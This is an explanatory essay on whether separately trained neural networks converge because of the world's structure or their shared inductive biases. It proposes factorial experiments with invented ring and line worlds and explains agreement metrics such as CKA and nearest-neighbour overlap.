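# Factorial experiments on why neural networks converge: separating the structure of the world from the biases of the learner

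## Why might separately trained networks come to represent the world alike?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network does well on a set of examples. Researchers often find that networks trained separately have organised the same material in similar ways, which is usually called convergence. There are two competing kinds of explanation. The networks may have both picked up the structure of the world their data came from, or they may agree because they are themselves alike, since engineers build them from the same parts and train them by the same methods for the same purposes. Factorial experiments offer a way to tell these explanations apart by training networks for every combination of several worlds and several kinds of network.

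Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains how representations are compared using two language models, which are networks trained on text, that are both given the words *dog*, *cat*, *wolf* and *jellyfish*. Each word produces a pattern of activity across thousands of artificial neurons, and the network's representation of the word is that pattern written as a list of numbers. The two networks can be compared by which words lie close together in each, but not number by number, because the twelfth neuron of one has nothing to do with the twelfth neuron of the other. In both networks *cat* will probably be near *dog*, with *jellyfish* farther away, though *dog* may well be closer to *cat* in one and to *wolf* in the other. The more of these relations the networks share, the more alike their representations are.

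Both the learner and the world it learns about could account for whether networks represent things alike or differently. The learner consists of the network's architecture and size, the training objective, the optimizer and the random seed. The architecture is how many layers of neurons the network has and how they connect. The objective is the quantity that training minimizes, which for a language model is usually the error in predicting the next word or piece of a word. The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce that quantity, and the random seed fixes the arbitrary weights from which it starts. Many different settings of the weights will fit the same text equally well, and a learner's inductive bias is whatever, apart from the data, leads it to one of them. The world is the process that generates the data. It includes latent variables, which are quantities that shape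 the data without appearing in them, as the weather shapes what people write about their holidays.

### Two hypotheses that credit the world

A gear in a gearbox contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number from it, its angle of rotation. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks most of the physical world is like this. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) set out a plan to test the idea and split the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same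 summaries.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. The world might compress well, but into summaries that don't match human vocabulary. Or it might compress well in several ways, so that different learners settle on different summaries. Experimenters could test abstractability without a learner by simulating a system in detail and checking whether the information that reaches its distant parts is low-dimensional. Testing convergence requires a learner, so Wentworth proposed training a predictor in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, then looking for those abstractions inside the predictor.

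The later essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives a sharper account of what would make an abstraction natural. It divides a system into parts and calls a latent variable natural over those parts if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires that the parts be independent of one another given the variable's value. The second, redundancy, requires that one can still recover the value when some of the parts are missing. In the weaker version, one can recover it without any one of the parts; in the stronger version, one can recover it from any single part. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Given the temperature, the molecules in one corner carry no further information about the molecules in a distant corner, and a thermometer gives the same reading in either place.

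Whether a system has a natural latent depends on how we choose its parts. A coin's flips are independent given its bias, but one or two flips are too few to estimate that bias, so a system of three flips has no natural latent. If we instead take 1,000 flips and treat each half as a single part, either half gives a decent estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent. The concept *dog* works the same way. One dog may have three legs, but a random thousand will show what dogs are generally like.

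*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses this definition to prove when one model's latent variables are guaranteed to be functions of another's. The philosopher W. V. Quine made famous the difficulty that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have quite different internals. Suppose that Alice and Bob each model two observations, X₁ and X₂, that they predict them identically, and that the latent variables of each account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. This is because X₁ and X₂ each suffice to determine Alice's latent, so it consists of information that the two share, and all such information passes through Bob's latent. Conversely, Alice is guaranteed a translation only if each observation alone determines her latent, because Bob could use either raw observation as his. Both results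 hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met.

The theorem gives a strong guarantee about information, but it rests on the strong premise that the two agents already predict alike. It doesn't establish whether a given network, trained in a given way, holds a natural latent in any accessible form, and Bob's latent may also contain a lot of other information. The theorem identifies cases in which a world could force learners to agree, but experiments are needed to test whether real learners do.

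Huh, Cheung and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a similar position by measuring existing networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a network that models either well enough ends up with a model of the events that produced them.

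To test this, Huh and colleagues fed pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's nearest neighbours the two networks shared. The better a language model was at modelling text, the more it agreed with the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks resembled one another more closely than the weaker ones did. However, the agreement between vision and language reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

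Three proposed pressures would make networks converge. The first is the number of tasks. Every task and every training example rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten. Synthetic worlds allow a direct test of this, since the experimenter can set the number of tasks. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, large networks are more likely to be able to express it, so two large networks with different architectures may both reach it where two small ones would stop at different approximations. The third is simplicity bias. A network with billions of weights could fit its data in countless convoluted ways, but deep networks tend towards simple fits, and the hypothesis is that this tendency grows with size.

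Simplicity bias is hard to fit into an argument that attributes convergence to the world. It is an inductive bias, and so a property of the learner, and two networks that share it could agree on a simple solution that the data do not single out. (Capacity is also a property of the learner, but in the argument it only determines how close a network gets to an optimum that the data and the objective fix.) Huh and colleagues connect simplicity to the world by supposing that the fundamental laws of nature are simple, in which case a bias towards simple fits would lead towards the truth. The bias may do so, but agreement among networks that all share it is not evidence that it does.

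The mathematical version of the hypothesis also varies the sensor but keeps the objective, since all its learners belong to one contrastive family. Huh and colleagues describe an idealized world of discrete events, in which a contrastive learner learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* comes to equal, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information, log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))], which is high when the two occur together more often than expected by chance. If every sensor records every event without loss, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for words, so learners trained on either arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues stress that real sensors do lose information; no photograph, for example, conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom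 of speech".

The evidence for the idea looks strongest for colour. Earlier work found that language models trained only on text arrange colour words much as human perception arranges the colours, and Huh and colleagues reproduced this finding. They then got roughly the same arrangement by counting how often colours occur near each other in photographs. That match would be hard to explain if the text and the photographs had no structure in common, though the method relied on co-occurrence in both cases.

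### The case for the learners

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the reverse position: shared abstractions are "almost entirely due to similarities present in the systems themselves". The argument removes these similarities one at a time. If one system has a colour camera and another a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. In another example, a player moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid of black or white pixels and can flip the pixel under it, scoring a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white one in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can list the right move for each of the 36 pixels and play perfectly without any notion of halves, while a program under pressure to be short will use "top half" and "bottom half". If the scoring instead rewards a white outer rim and a black central square, the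 short program will need "rim" and "square", even though the grid and the moves available are the same.

The post uses thought experiments, not trained networks. It argues that each case adds a condition to the hypothesis, so that the systems must have similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals. With all four conditions, the hypothesis is close to the claim that identical systems agree, which nobody disputes.

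A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that systems need mostly the same environment to converge, but not similar goals or constraints. Finding that systems with different goals or constraints don't converge would be among the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. The defender added that the pressures on a system must reward fairly general capabilities and the system must actually acquire them, since weaker or narrower systems will use only some of the natural abstractions. On this view, the program with the long list is not a counterexample, because reasoning without natural abstractions is possible but inefficient. Another commenter questioned what counts as the environment in the pixel game. If both players are on one board, each has to predict the other, so the halves, rim and square all become features of the environment.

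The reply makes the hypothesis testable, but it also lets defenders explain away any disagreement between two networks as a lack of capability. An experimenter can prevent this by deciding beforehand what counts as capable, for instance by comparing only networks that predict equally well.

A middle position draws on an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar outlines, although their ancestors looked nothing alike, because both have to move fast through water. Squid hunt in the same water but look quite different because they have no backbone. Evolution does converge, but the convergence depends on what the lineages already had in common. On this view, networks should agree when they learn from similar data under similar pressures, above all the pressure to compress, and the agreement should break down at some point as the architecture, objective or optimizer changes. Abstractions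 would then be convergent but not natural, so someone who holds this view can accept nearly all the evidence of agreement without concluding that it reflects the structure of the world.

People disagree about what would happen if an experimenter changed the learner but kept the world the same. Believers in natural abstractions expect capable networks to keep representing the world alike, their opponents expect them to stop, and those in between expect the similarity to survive some changes but not others.

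### Why comparing public models cannot decide

Most measurements of convergence use models that companies and universities have already released, because training new ones is expensive. These models were not chosen as an experiment, and they often differ in several ways at once. A newer model is often larger than its predecessor, has seen more data and may have a different objective. Model makers also imitate one another, and Huh and colleagues themselves list researchers' shared preferences and the influence of available hardware among the possible causes of convergence. Quanta Magazine points out that when models share training data, stronger ones may resemble each other simply because they are better at picking up the dataset's quirks.

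Independent training data would help separate the effects of shared data from those of a shared world, but *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that complete independence is unattainable at the scale of today's large models. The paper says that how to separate the two "remains an open question." As a control, the study compared randomly initialized networks with the same architectures and found almost no similarity, so architecture alone cannot produce the agreement. This does not rule out inductive bias, which acts during training, because the control networks were untrained.

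Statistical analysis of existing models can only partly separate the possible causes of convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) estimates how well ten properties, including size, depth, objective and amount of training data, predict agreement across all 435 pairs of 30 public models. Agreement tended to be higher when the less-trained model had more training data. But depth is correlated with size in these models, and size with modality, so the analysis needs a ridge penalty, which keeps the estimates stable when predictors overlap. The penalty spreads the estimated effect among correlated properties, so the estimates cannot be used to identify which of them produced the agreement.

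Results therefore differ between collections of models, and each may be right for its own collection. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) finds that architectural family is the main predictor of similarity between vision models. Transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another through attention, form one cluster, and convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters, form a looser one. *MOSAIC* (2026), which compares models for microscope images of tissue, finds instead that a shared objective adds more to similarity on average (0.076) than a shared architectural family (0.051). *MOSAIC* acknowledges that the effects of objective and architecture partly coincide in one of its datasets, because the only model trained on labelled examples there is also the only pure convolutional network.

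Comparisons between networks are more informative when the models are carefully selected. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses 35 vision models that vary in architecture and objective but share the same training data. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses several matched sets to test how widely each dimension of a model's object representations recurs in other models. One set has 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task. Another has seven models with the same architecture and objective, trained on different collections of images. No single inductive bias accounted for the recurrence, and the choice of training data also made little difference, with one exception. Among four models that differed only in their data,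 the one trained only on faces scored 0.056 for universality, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on diverse objects.

All seven collections consist of pictures that people took and put on the web, so swapping one for another barely changes the world the networks learn from, and a set of faces is a narrow slice of that same world. These comparisons therefore vary the learner much more than the world. To attribute agreement to the world, an experimenter has to vary each while holding the other fixed, within one design, and check whether networks that share a world agree more than networks that don't. Wentworth's 2021 plan already allowed for this, since it proposed training various systems in various environments and seeing which abstractions each one learns.

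## Which comparisons would show that agreement follows the world?

Wentworth's plan is the outline of a crossed, or factorial, design. With two versions each of two factors, such as the world and the architecture, the experimenter trains networks for all four combinations. Changing one factor at a time would take fewer networks, but it could not show whether one factor's effect depends on the other.

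An experiment on small game-playing networks illustrates the arithmetic of a factorial experiment. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained networks to steer an agent around a seven-by-seven grid and pick up a red ball within 32 steps, seeing only the squares in front of it. A network with a memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than one without, which seemed to show the value of memory. But the network with a memory was also nearly four times as large, and it could count the steps, which helps when time is limited. Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained memory-free networks of two sizes, with and without an input giving the time, and compared their success rates on new maps.

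| | Without the clock | With the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 61.9% | 90.7% |
| Wide network | 65.1% | 91.7% |

The clock adds 28.8 points to the small network and 26.6 to the wide one, so its main effect is the average, 27.7 points. Width adds 3.2 points without the clock and 1.0 with it, for a main effect of 2.1. The interaction, which is the difference between the two clock effects, is only 2.2 points, so the clock helps about equally at either size. If the clock had helped only the wide network, its main effect would have been an average that described neither network's gain. The wide network with the clock but no memory came within 3.3 points of the network with memory.

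### A ring, a line and two architectures

In an experiment on convergence, each score belongs to a pair of networks, so we must average over pairs. The following example and its numbers are invented. Twelve towns with made-up names lie along a road, which is a ring in one world and a line in the other. The networks train on sentences that give the number of stops between two towns, and they never see a map. Both worlds use the same names and sentence form.

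The experimenter shuffles the towns before placing them on the line. If the towns kept their order from the ring, the line would preserve 11 of the ring's 12 pairs of neighbours, and networks trained on different worlds would agree for that reason alone.

The two architectures are a transformer and a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. With ten seeds for each combination of world and architecture, there are 40 networks and 780 pairs. Of these, 180 share both world and architecture and differ only in seed, 200 share only the world, 200 share only the architecture, and 200 share neither. The experimenter scores each pair from 0 to 1 for how similarly the two networks arrange the twelve names, then averages the scores within each type of pair.

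The world contrast is the agreement between different types of learner trained on the same world, minus the agreement between different types trained on different worlds. Because the learners differ in both terms, a shared architecture cannot produce the difference. The learner contrast is the agreement between learners of the same type trained on different worlds, minus the agreement between different types trained on different worlds.

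| Invented scores | World-driven | Learner-driven | High everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same world, different learner | 0.79 | 0.35 | about 0.80 |
| Different world, same learner | 0.32 | 0.75 | about 0.80 |
| Both different | 0.25 | 0.30 | about 0.80 |
| **World contrast** | 0.54 | 0.05 | about 0 |
| **Learner contrast** | 0.07 | 0.45 | about 0 |

If agreement follows the world, a transformer and a recurrent network that learned the same road will arrange the towns alike, while two transformers that learned different roads will not. Pairs that differ only in seed are not part of either contrast, but their agreement gives a ceiling for the other scores. If they agree at 0.82 and pairs with different architectures agree at 0.79, then changing the architecture barely reduces agreement.

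In the learner-driven outcome, the arrangement depends mainly on the architecture, and some of that dependence may exist before training. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, compared recurrent networks with two activation functions (rules by which a neuron turns its summed input into an output), ReLU and tanh. On one task, trained and untrained ReLU networks resembled each other more, on average, than they resembled tanh networks. Scoring untrained networks on the same inputs shows how much of the difference between learners the architecture produces without training.

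In the last column, networks that learned the ring agree just as well with networks that learned the line as with each other, so the high scores must come from something common to all the runs. Anyone who had trained networks only on the ring would miss this and report an agreement of 0.80 between a transformer and a recurrent network as strong evidence of convergence. The common factor might be the spelling of the names, the form of the sentences, the objective, or an inductive bias that both architectures share. The score might also be high even for unrelated representations. The contrasts rule out the difference between the roads as the source of the agreement, but they cannot distinguish among these other explanations.

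Averaging can also hide an interaction. Suppose the two architectures agree at 0.79 when both learn the ring but at only 0.29 when both learn the line, while pairs that share neither world nor architecture agree at 0.25. The world contrast is then 0.54 on the ring and 0.04 on the line. The average, 0.29, suggests that the world has a moderate influence, but nearly all of the effect comes from the ring. Experimenters should therefore report the contrast for each world before averaging.

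Most published comparisons lack some of these types of pair. *FlowGenesis* (2026), for example, varies only the learner. It studies networks that change their own size during training, and compares agreement between networks that started at the same size with agreement between networks that started at different sizes. The two ranges overlapped, so starting size appeared to matter little more than the seed.

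Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran a much larger crossed design, again varying the learner. They trained recurrent networks for every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularization (a penalty on large weights). With 30 seeds for each of the 96 combinations, they trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The geometry of the representations clustered by architecture and by activation function. The fixed points (states where a network's activity comes to rest) and the routes between them varied far less.

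These results include an informal world contrast. Networks that had to remember three binary inputs used eight stable fixed points, one for each possible memory, whereas networks that had to add up a noisy signal used an approximate line of fixed points. The layout of the fixed points followed the task across architectures, though in the adding task it still clustered by activation function. The study did not score agreement between networks trained on different tasks, so it cannot quantify the contrast, but it does show that the same networks can look learner-driven by one measure and task-driven by another.

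### Moving the latent variables

A large world contrast still leaves some doubt about what the learners have in common. No two towns on the ring are more than six stops apart, but distances on the line run up to eleven, and the towns at the ends have more of the large ones. Two architectures could agree because both learned which town names go with large numbers, even if neither learned the layout of the road.

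A stronger test is to change only the latent variables, here the positions of the towns, and predict the consequences before any training. For example, the towns at stops 2 and 8 of the 12-stop ring, which are opposite each other, could swap places. A town that was one stop from the first of them would then be five stops away, and a town that was five stops away would be one stop away. Of the 66 distances between towns, 16 would change and 50 would stay the same. Every town would still have two others at each distance from one to five stops and one at six, so the mix of distances would stay the same, both overall and for each town. Simple counts of names and numbers would therefore be the same before and after the swap.

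The experimenter writes down the 16 expected changes, trains both architectures from scratch on the new sentences, and checks each architecture separately. In the representation, the towns predicted to move apart or together should have done so, and the rest should have stayed roughly where they were. The prediction concerns the directions of the changes more than their exact amounts, since one learner might stretch or bend the ring in a way another does not. The changes also have to be larger than those that come from retraining on the old ring with new seeds. Swaps of different sizes make the test more demanding, because exchanging two neighbouring towns alters each affected distance by one stop, while exchanging opposite towns alters some by four.

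This test is harder to pass than a test of agreement alone, because an architecture's fixed preferences are the same before and after the swap and so cannot explain why its representation changed in the predicted direction. If the transformer's representation follows the swap and the recurrent network's does not, the experimenter has found an interaction and knows which learner is responsible. A drop in the agreement score would not identify the learner.

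Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, provides a framework suited to this test. It takes the coordinates of 5,075 real cities as the world and trains transformers on geometric questions about them, such as the distance between two cities. The networks see code numbers for the cities and the answers, but never the coordinates. A program computes every answer from the coordinates, so changing them updates the training data consistently.

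Park used this property to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic rather than to move existing ones. The networks were all transformers, and Park notes that a full test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would need different architectures. The new cities were introduced by further training a network already trained on the old ones. When the further training used only distance questions, the network could use the new cities for those questions and nothing else, but when it used angle questions, the knowledge carried over substantially to other tasks. A failed prediction after further training may therefore reflect how the network incorporated the update. Training from scratch avoids this problem.

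### A world with a natural latent and a world without one

Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, learners agree because the world contains natural latents. This implies an interaction between world and learner, in which different learners agree more in a world that has a natural latent than in one that doesn't. Experimenters can build both kinds of world synthetically.

One world with a natural latent has a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 18 observables that copy it. Each copy is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. Mediation holds exactly, because the observables are independent once we know the bit. Redundancy holds only approximately, because a single observable is wrong 10% of the time. Grouping the observables helps, as it did with the coin flips, because a majority vote within either half is right about 99.9% of the time. The theorem of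 Wentworth and Lorell also gives much tighter guarantees for a few large groups than for many small observables.

For the coin, they calculate how good such an approximation can be. If every bias is equally likely and the coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000, knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first (a fair coin flip has one bit). Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is close to one half.

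In the world without a natural latent, the 18 observables are independent fair bits and the hidden variable is their parity, which is whether the number of ones is even or odd. Redundancy fails completely because any 17 of the observables give no information about the parity. Mediation also fails, because the parity and any 17 observables together determine the eighteenth. A constant would satisfy both conditions in this world, but only because it carries no information. In both worlds, the networks see all 18 observables and learn to report the hidden variable.

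Learners rarely receive identical data, which is why we would expect more agreement in the first world. *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem*, a forum post about functions that tolerate missing inputs, argues that a feature must be fairly insensitive to individual inputs if agents with different inputs are to agree on its value. The majority value of a set of bits can usually be inferred when a tenth of them are missing, but their parity can't be inferred if even one is missing.

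Another post, *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, shows that most functions resemble parity in this respect. For nearly every function that turns a million bits into one, someone who knows all but 50 of the inputs knows almost nothing about the output. Natural latents are exceptions, and the hypothesis is partly that the physical world is rich in such exceptions.

The theorem guarantees nothing about the parity, but learners could still agree on it, so the prediction is comparative. Any two networks that solve the task will represent the parity in their final layer, because it is the task's answer. Comparing their earlier layers is therefore more informative, since they could compute the parity there in different ways.

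Parity is also much harder to learn, which is a serious complication. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026), Kövér, Butoi and colleagues report that transformers reliably learn majority but fail on parity, even though some settings of their weights compute it. They explain this by sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped individually. Every input to an *N*-bit parity function has sensitivity *N*, while only nearly balanced inputs to a majority vote have sensitivity above zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely computes a function with many inputs of low sensitivity. The weights that compute parity occupy a region so thin that random initialization has no chance of landing in it.

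*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) shows that the same problem occurs outside transformers, in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Such a network needs only *k* + 1 hidden neurons to compute the parity of *k* bits. But for large *k*, the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, is almost zero nearly everywhere. Gradient descent with added random noise then changes the weights almost at random, and the number of steps it needs to make any real progress grows exponentially with *k*.

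Low agreement in the parity world could therefore simply mean that the networks never learned it. In Park's experiments, for example, networks trained only to decide whether two line segments cross failed at the task, and their representations had almost no similarity to those of networks trained on other tasks. Park attributes the low similarity to the failure and leaves those networks out of the averages.

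One remedy is to use fewer observables, perhaps four or five, and compare only networks that reach the same accuracy in both worlds. Another is to choose initial weights that make parity learnable. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) studies how success depends on initialization and proves that, under some conditions, a network fails if its initial gradient aligns too weakly with the target. But such weights change the learner and could create agreement by starting every network close to the same solution. The experimenter would have to use them in both worlds to keep the comparison fair.

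A third world could help to separate redundancy from difficulty. In this world, the hidden bit would appear in only one observable, and the others would be independent random bits. Mediation would hold, redundancy would fail, and the learner would only have to find the right observable. Shoshani and Shamir's results on large parities do not apply to this case. The proof by Kövér and colleagues does rule this case out for transformers when the input is long enough, so the inputs would have to stay short here too. If different learners solved this world and the world of noisy copies equally well but agreed less in this one, the lack of redundancy would explain the difference better than task difficulty.

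### Counting networks instead of pairs

All these comparisons require a common probe set, because an agreement score compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. In the invented example, the probe set is the twelve town names, which both worlds share. If the worlds used different names, the experimenter would have to match the names between them, and the choice of matching would affect the score. Maheswaranathan and colleagues likewise fed the same test signals to all the networks they compared on a task.

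A replicate is an independent repetition that shows how much a result varies by chance. In these experiments, each separately trained network is a replicate. Probe inputs are easy to add, but they are not replicates, because even a thousand inputs to one network cannot show how another seed would have turned out. For this reason, Reveron-Fonseca takes the seed as the unit of analysis and does not count the 64 test maps as replicates.

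The number of seeds limits how small a p-value Reveron-Fonseca's test can produce. Each seed gives one difference between two conditions, and if the conditions were equivalent, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore tries every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as extreme as the real one. If all the differences point the same way, only two combinations do, the real one and the one with every sign reversed. With ten seeds the p-value is then 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With five it is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), which studies whether networks with different training histories end up with similar representations, uses 20 paired seeds in its main experiment and five in three of its controls.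 According to the paper, those controls have less power to detect differences.

The 40 networks in the invented example yield 780 pairwise agreement scores, but each network contributes to 39 of them, so one badly trained network lowers all 39. A standard test that treated the scores as 780 independent observations would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

Permuting the networks' labels solves this. To test the world contrast, the experimenter leaves the table of 780 scores unchanged and shuffles the labels "ring" and "line" among the 20 networks of each architecture, keeping ten of each. The experimenter then recalculates the contrast, using the new labels to determine which pairs count as sharing a world. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the fraction of shuffled contrasts at least as large as the real one. A badly trained network's 39 low scores stay together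 in every shuffle, so the test accounts for the dependence between pairs. Shuffling the 780 scores themselves would destroy that dependence and again make the result look more certain than it is.

Shuffling the world labels within each architecture also preserves any effect of the learner, so it cannot be mistaken for an effect of the world. For the learner contrast, the experimenter instead shuffles the architecture labels within each world. It is safest to give each of the 40 networks its own seed. Two transformers with the same seed would start from the same weights, which alone could make them agree across worlds and inflate the learner contrast.

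More seeds are not always the answer, because scores vary for several reasons. Reveron-Fonseca separates these by training 30 seeds of each type of network, testing each network on 64 maps, and repeating the tests three times with the weights fixed. The model for the outcome *y* of seed *s* on map *m* in repetition *r* is

*y*ₛₘᵣ = μ + *a*ₛ + *b*ₘ + (*ab*)ₛₘ + *e*ₛₘᵣ

where μ is the overall average, *a* is the effect of the seed, *b* is the difficulty of the map, *ab* is the extent to which a particular seed finds a particular map easier or harder than expected, and *e* is evaluation noise, the variation that remains when the same network repeats the same map.

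How much each source contributes depends on what the experimenter measures. For the success rate, evaluation noise accounted for 25% of the variance across seeds in the gap between the two types of network. Detecting a true gap of 20 points would take 3 seeds, a gap of 10 points would take 11, and a gap of 5 points would take 43. Testing each network three times would reduce the 43 seeds only to 36. But when Reveron-Fonseca recorded a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had acquired the task, evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance. Detecting a 10-point difference on this measure would take 93 seeds with one evaluation each, or 46 with three.

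The same division works for convergence. Training more networks reduces the error from variation between seeds, and using more probe inputs reduces the noise from the choice of inputs. Worlds correspond to the maps, and their number limits how far a result generalises. For the small memory-free network, maps differed so much that testing on 64 of them would leave a margin of error of about 7 points on its success rate on new maps, even with unlimited seeds. An experiment with one ring and one line is even more limited. It can support conclusions only about those two roads, however many networks are trained. A claim about rings and lines in general needs many of each, with the towns in a different order every time.

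## How is agreement between two networks measured?

Every contrast in a crossed design is calculated from a similarity score for each pair of networks, and there are many such scores. Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which is based on the number of nearest neighbours the two networks share. Much other work uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the networks' full tables of similarities between inputs. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but they can rank the same networks in opposite orders.

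### Two scores worked by hand

Take six towns, P to U, and three invented networks that each represent a town by the activation of a single neuron.

| | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −6 | −4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | −6 | −4 | 4 | 6 |
| Network C | −13 | −7 | −3 | 3 | 7 | 13 |

For the nearest-neighbour overlap, we choose a number of neighbours *k*, list each input's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks, and average the share that the two lists have in common:

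overlap = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*(*i*) ∩ *N*′(*i*)| / *k*

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and *N*(*i*) and *N*′(*i*) are the two lists for input *i*. With *k* = 1, the towns in network A form the pairs PQ, RS and TU, where the two towns in each pair are each other's nearest neighbours. Network B orders the pairs differently but keeps each pair together, so its overlap with A is 1. In network C, Q is closer to R than to P, and S is closer to T than to R. Only P and U keep the nearest neighbour they had in A, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

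CKA starts from a table for each network, *X* and *Y*, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. After subtracting each neuron's average, we calculate

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Each entry of the matrix *X*ᵀ*Y* pairs a neuron in the first network with a neuron in the second, and equals the product of their activations summed over all inputs. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the linear version of CKA. Other versions first apply a nonlinear function to the similarities between inputs, which gives close pairs more weight.

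With one neuron per network, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons. For A and B the products sum to 6 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 16 + 36 = 56, and each network's squares sum to 106, so CKA is 56²/(106 × 106) = 0.28. For A and C it is 218²/(106 × 454) = 0.99. A is therefore more similar to C under CKA, but more similar to B when nearest neighbours are compared.

Rotating a network's representation or enlarging it evenly changes neither score, so C's scores are not lowered by its being about twice as spread out as A. Stretching the representation in only one direction can change both scores. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are among the *k* closest, so it stays the same when distant inputs move, as long as they stay out of the lists of neighbours. CKA uses the sizes of the activations, so inputs far from the average dominate it. In the comparison of A with B, towns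 T and U supply 52 of the 56.

### Recovering the world is a different test

Two networks can agree without either having recovered the structure of the world. In a synthetic world, the experimenter can test recovery directly by fitting a map from a network's activations to the known latent variables. For the ring of towns, a linear map would take each town's activations to its coordinates on a circle. The experimenter fits the map on some of the towns and checks how well it places the others. The test is worthless without this check, because a linear map from a few hundred neurons can generally put twelve towns in any positions. Park's world has 5,075 cities, so the experimenter can hold out many of them.

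Two networks can score high on recovery and low on agreement, or the reverse. Suppose each network has one neuron that carries the latent variable exactly and a second, with three times the standard deviation, that carries a signal unique to that network. If the three signals are uncorrelated, a fitted map recovers the latent variable perfectly from either network, yet their linear CKA is 1/82, or about 0.01. Conversely, two networks that arranged the towns by the spelling of their names would agree perfectly but contain no information about the road.

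Researchers also fit maps from one network's activations to another's. These maps measure agreement rather than recovery, because no latent variable is involved. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared three kinds of map on convolutional networks trained to recognise images. A linear map can rotate, stretch and mix the activations, a Procrustes map can only rotate or reflect them, and a permutation can only reorder the neurons. Procrustes maps aligned the networks nearly as well as linear maps did, so most of the difference between the networks was a rotation or reflection, which CKA and neighbour overlap ignore.

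Reordering the neurons was enough to make networks that differed only in their seed agree substantially. This agreement fell when Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network before reordering. In ResNet18, a standard image network, the highest score of any layer dropped from 0.721 to 0.581. Such networks therefore agree partly neuron by neuron, which a score that ignores rotation cannot detect.

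### How width and depth inflate the scores

To interpret any score, we need to know what unrelated networks would get. For neighbour overlap, they would average *k*/(*n* − 1) whatever their size, where *k* is the number of neighbours compared and *n* is the number of inputs. Huh and colleagues compared ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, which puts chance at about 0.01 for one pair of layers, so their score of 0.16 was low but well above chance.

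For CKA, chance depends on the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain why. On a limited set of inputs, any two unrelated neurons will be slightly correlated by accident, and CKA adds up the squares of these accidents over every pairing of neurons. Wider networks have more pairings. If the activations are independent random numbers, the score comes out at roughly

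√[ *d*/(*n* + *d*) × *d*′/(*n* + *d*′) ]

where *d* and *d*′ are the numbers of neurons. With 100 neurons in each network and only twelve towns as probes, that is about 0.9. An experimenter could easily get high scores in every row of the ring-and-line table this way.

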